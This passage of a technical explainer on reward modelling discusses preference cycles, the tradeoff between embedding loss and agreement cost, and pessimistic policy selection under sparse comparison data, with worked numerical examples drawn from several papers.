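SHP has the smallest margin but performs better than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to SHP's higher connectivity. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus more on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. UltraFeedback performs best and has a larger margin than SHP, but it also has the advantage of coming from the same source as the test pairs.

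Four datasets are too few to separate these explanations, and the measurements of margin and connectivity both have problems. The table gives fitted margins, but the theorem is about true ones. As log-odds, fitted margins around 10 imply near-certainty, which the heads' accuracy doesn't justify. Margins this large probably arise because the data are nearly separable, so their size may mostly reflect when training stopped. Connectivity should equal 1 when the training and test pairs have the same distribution, but the estimate for UltraFeedback is 0.0009. The smallest eigenvalue probably reflects directions in which the samples barely vary, so the ranking of the datasets is more informative than the values.

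### Preferences that run in a circle

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) starts with three responses. People choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, each with probability 2/3. This can happen even when every individual is consistent. Three raters who rank the responses 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 produce these majorities, which is known as Condorcet's paradox.

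Each step around the circle has log-odds of log 2, so the three steps add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, but the differences in any reward around the circle add up to 0. If people compare the pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% every time. Its loss is 0.693 per comparison. Predicting the true probabilities would give a loss of 0.637, so the excess loss is 0.057.

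Dong and colleagues split this excess into two parts. A reward model must give the same reward to responses with the same features. Let p̄ be the true choice probability for a pair, and p̃ its average over all the pairs that have the same features. Then

excess loss = average KL(p̄ ‖ p̃) + average KL(p̃ ‖ model's prediction)

The first term, the embedding loss, comes from averaging over responses that the features can't distinguish. The second, the agreement cost, comes from the mismatch between those averages and the reward.

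In the example, the responses have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish the first response from the third. The second response loses to one of them and beats the other, so its average win rate against them is 50%. With both features, the model can distinguish all three responses, which reveals that the preferences form a cycle.

| Features used | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Lowest total |
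|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Richer features shrink the embedding loss because fewer distinct responses share the same features and get averaged together. They can also raise the agreement loss by exposing a cycle in the preferences that coarser averages hid. Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds on the two losses that move in opposite directions as features are added, and conclude that the best number of features depends on the dataset.

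Richer features can't raise the lowest total loss if they retain everything in the old ones, because any reward the old features could express is still available. Cycles in the choices limit how much richer features can help, but they don't give a developer who wants the lowest loss a reason to discard features.

Dong and colleagues measured both terms on synthetic raters with conflicting tastes and on two real datasets, Jester (joke ratings) and Sushi (people's rankings of types of sushi). A pretrained sentence model supplied the features for the real datasets. They fitted one score to each group of items that the features could not distinguish. As the number of feature dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose on all three datasets. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

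For nested features, cycles alone can't explain that minimum. Fitting one score per group is a convex problem, so dividing the groups further can't worsen a completed fit to the same data. The rise could come from stopping gradient descent before it converges, or from weighting the pairs differently in fitting and evaluation. In the matching DPO experiments, Dong and colleagues kept the language model fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group. They didn't refit those rewards, which could itself explain a rise in the total there. Richer features can also increase the loss on new data through overfitting, with or without cycles.

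### When the responses change during training

Dong and colleagues also claim that training the features and the reward together doesn't reliably find the best balance between the two terms. Unlike ordinary joint training on a fixed set of choices, their procedure multiplies the probability of every response after each round of fitting by a factor proportional to exp(βr), where r is the fitted reward and β is positive. This resembles repeatedly training a language model to earn higher rewards and collecting comparisons of its new responses. If β = 1 and one response's reward stays log 2 above another's, the ratio of their probabilities doubles each round and is 1,024 times its original value after ten rounds.

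This shift increases the embedding error if the features are worst at capturing differences between high-reward responses. It can likewise increase the share of cycles. The fitting step doesn't control either effect, so neither quantity has to fall from one round to the next.

Dong and colleagues prove that the procedure can settle only where every response that still occurs has the same reward. This follows almost directly from the update, since any difference in reward makes some responses more common, and it would be true even of a perfect reward.

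In a ten-round synthetic test, the total excess loss and the embedding error grew, while the agreement cost rose or fell depending on the number of dimensions. Each round measured the loss on a different mix of responses, so these results don't show that the reward model got worse on the original choices. They suggest a risk in repeatedly training against a reward, which is a different problem from trained features drifting on fixed data.

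### Acting on thin data

A reward can be accurate on almost every recorded comparison and still lead to a bad decision. Zhu and colleagues show this with four options and a linear reward whose true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between options 1 and 2, one is between options 2 and 3, and none involve option 4.

Option 2 is worse than option 3, but it has a 27% chance of winning their single comparison. If it wins, the fit makes the first weight as large as possible. Zhu and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector to 2, which allows a first weight of about 1.36. The table shows this case for n = 10,000, assuming that the fit gets the second weight exactly right.

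| Option | Features | True reward | Fitted reward | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −2.54 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −2.64 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

A greedy policy picks option 1, which has the highest fitted reward but a true reward 1.0 below that of option 4, the best choice. This happens about 27% of the time, so the expected loss is near 0.27. It stays there however large n becomes, because options 2 and 3 are compared at most once.

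Zhu and colleagues state the result as an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every sample size n above 1. One step in their proof requires n to be above 500, but the result also holds for smaller samples. When option 2 wins, the first weight is almost always positive, which puts option 1 above option 4 whatever the second weight is.

The error bound for linear rewards still holds, because it averages the error over the recorded comparisons. The first weight is wrong by 2.36, but it affects only one comparison in 10,000, so it adds 0.02 to the root mean square error in the margins. Refitting from other starting points wouldn't reveal this error either, because every run returns the same wrong weight.

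The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose is pessimism. The developer considers all the weights that are statistically compatible with the data and judges each policy by the worst of them. With a single prompt, an option with features φ gets the score

(φ − v) · ŵ − f √((φ − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ − v))

Here ŵ is the fitted weight vector, Σ is the matrix called Σ_train above, f is the size of the error the bound allows, and v is the feature vector of a reference option. A small positive λ keeps the inverse finite. The square root is large when the data contain little information about how the option compares with the reference.

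The last column of the table uses option 3 as the reference, with f = 4/√n and a negligible λ. Options 1 and 2 each receive a penalty of about 4 points because their scores depend on the single comparison. Option 4's penalty is only 0.04 because it differs from option 3 in the same feature that separates options 1 and 2, which people have compared 9,999 times. The pessimistic policy therefore picks option 4. With fewer than about 1,600 comparisons, it would pick option 3, giving up only 0.1 points. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, Zhu and colleagues found that the pessimistic policy's loss shrank as the data grew, while the greedy policy's did not.

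Pessimism depends heavily on the reference. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. In their example that is option 2, which appears in every comparison. With this reference, option 1 is the well-covered alternative, so the pessimistic policy picks option 1 and loses 1.0. Their guarantee is useful only when the data link the reference closely to the best option, which a developer can't fully check without knowing which option is best.

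Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward is a neural network. They see a practical substitute in the penalty that InstructGPT's developers applied when the language model moved away from its original behaviour while learning to earn higher rewards. The penalty keeps the model's responses closer to the ones that people compared. The confidence set behind the pessimistic score also assumes fixed features, and Zhu and colleagues leave open how to construct a valid one when the features change slowly during training.
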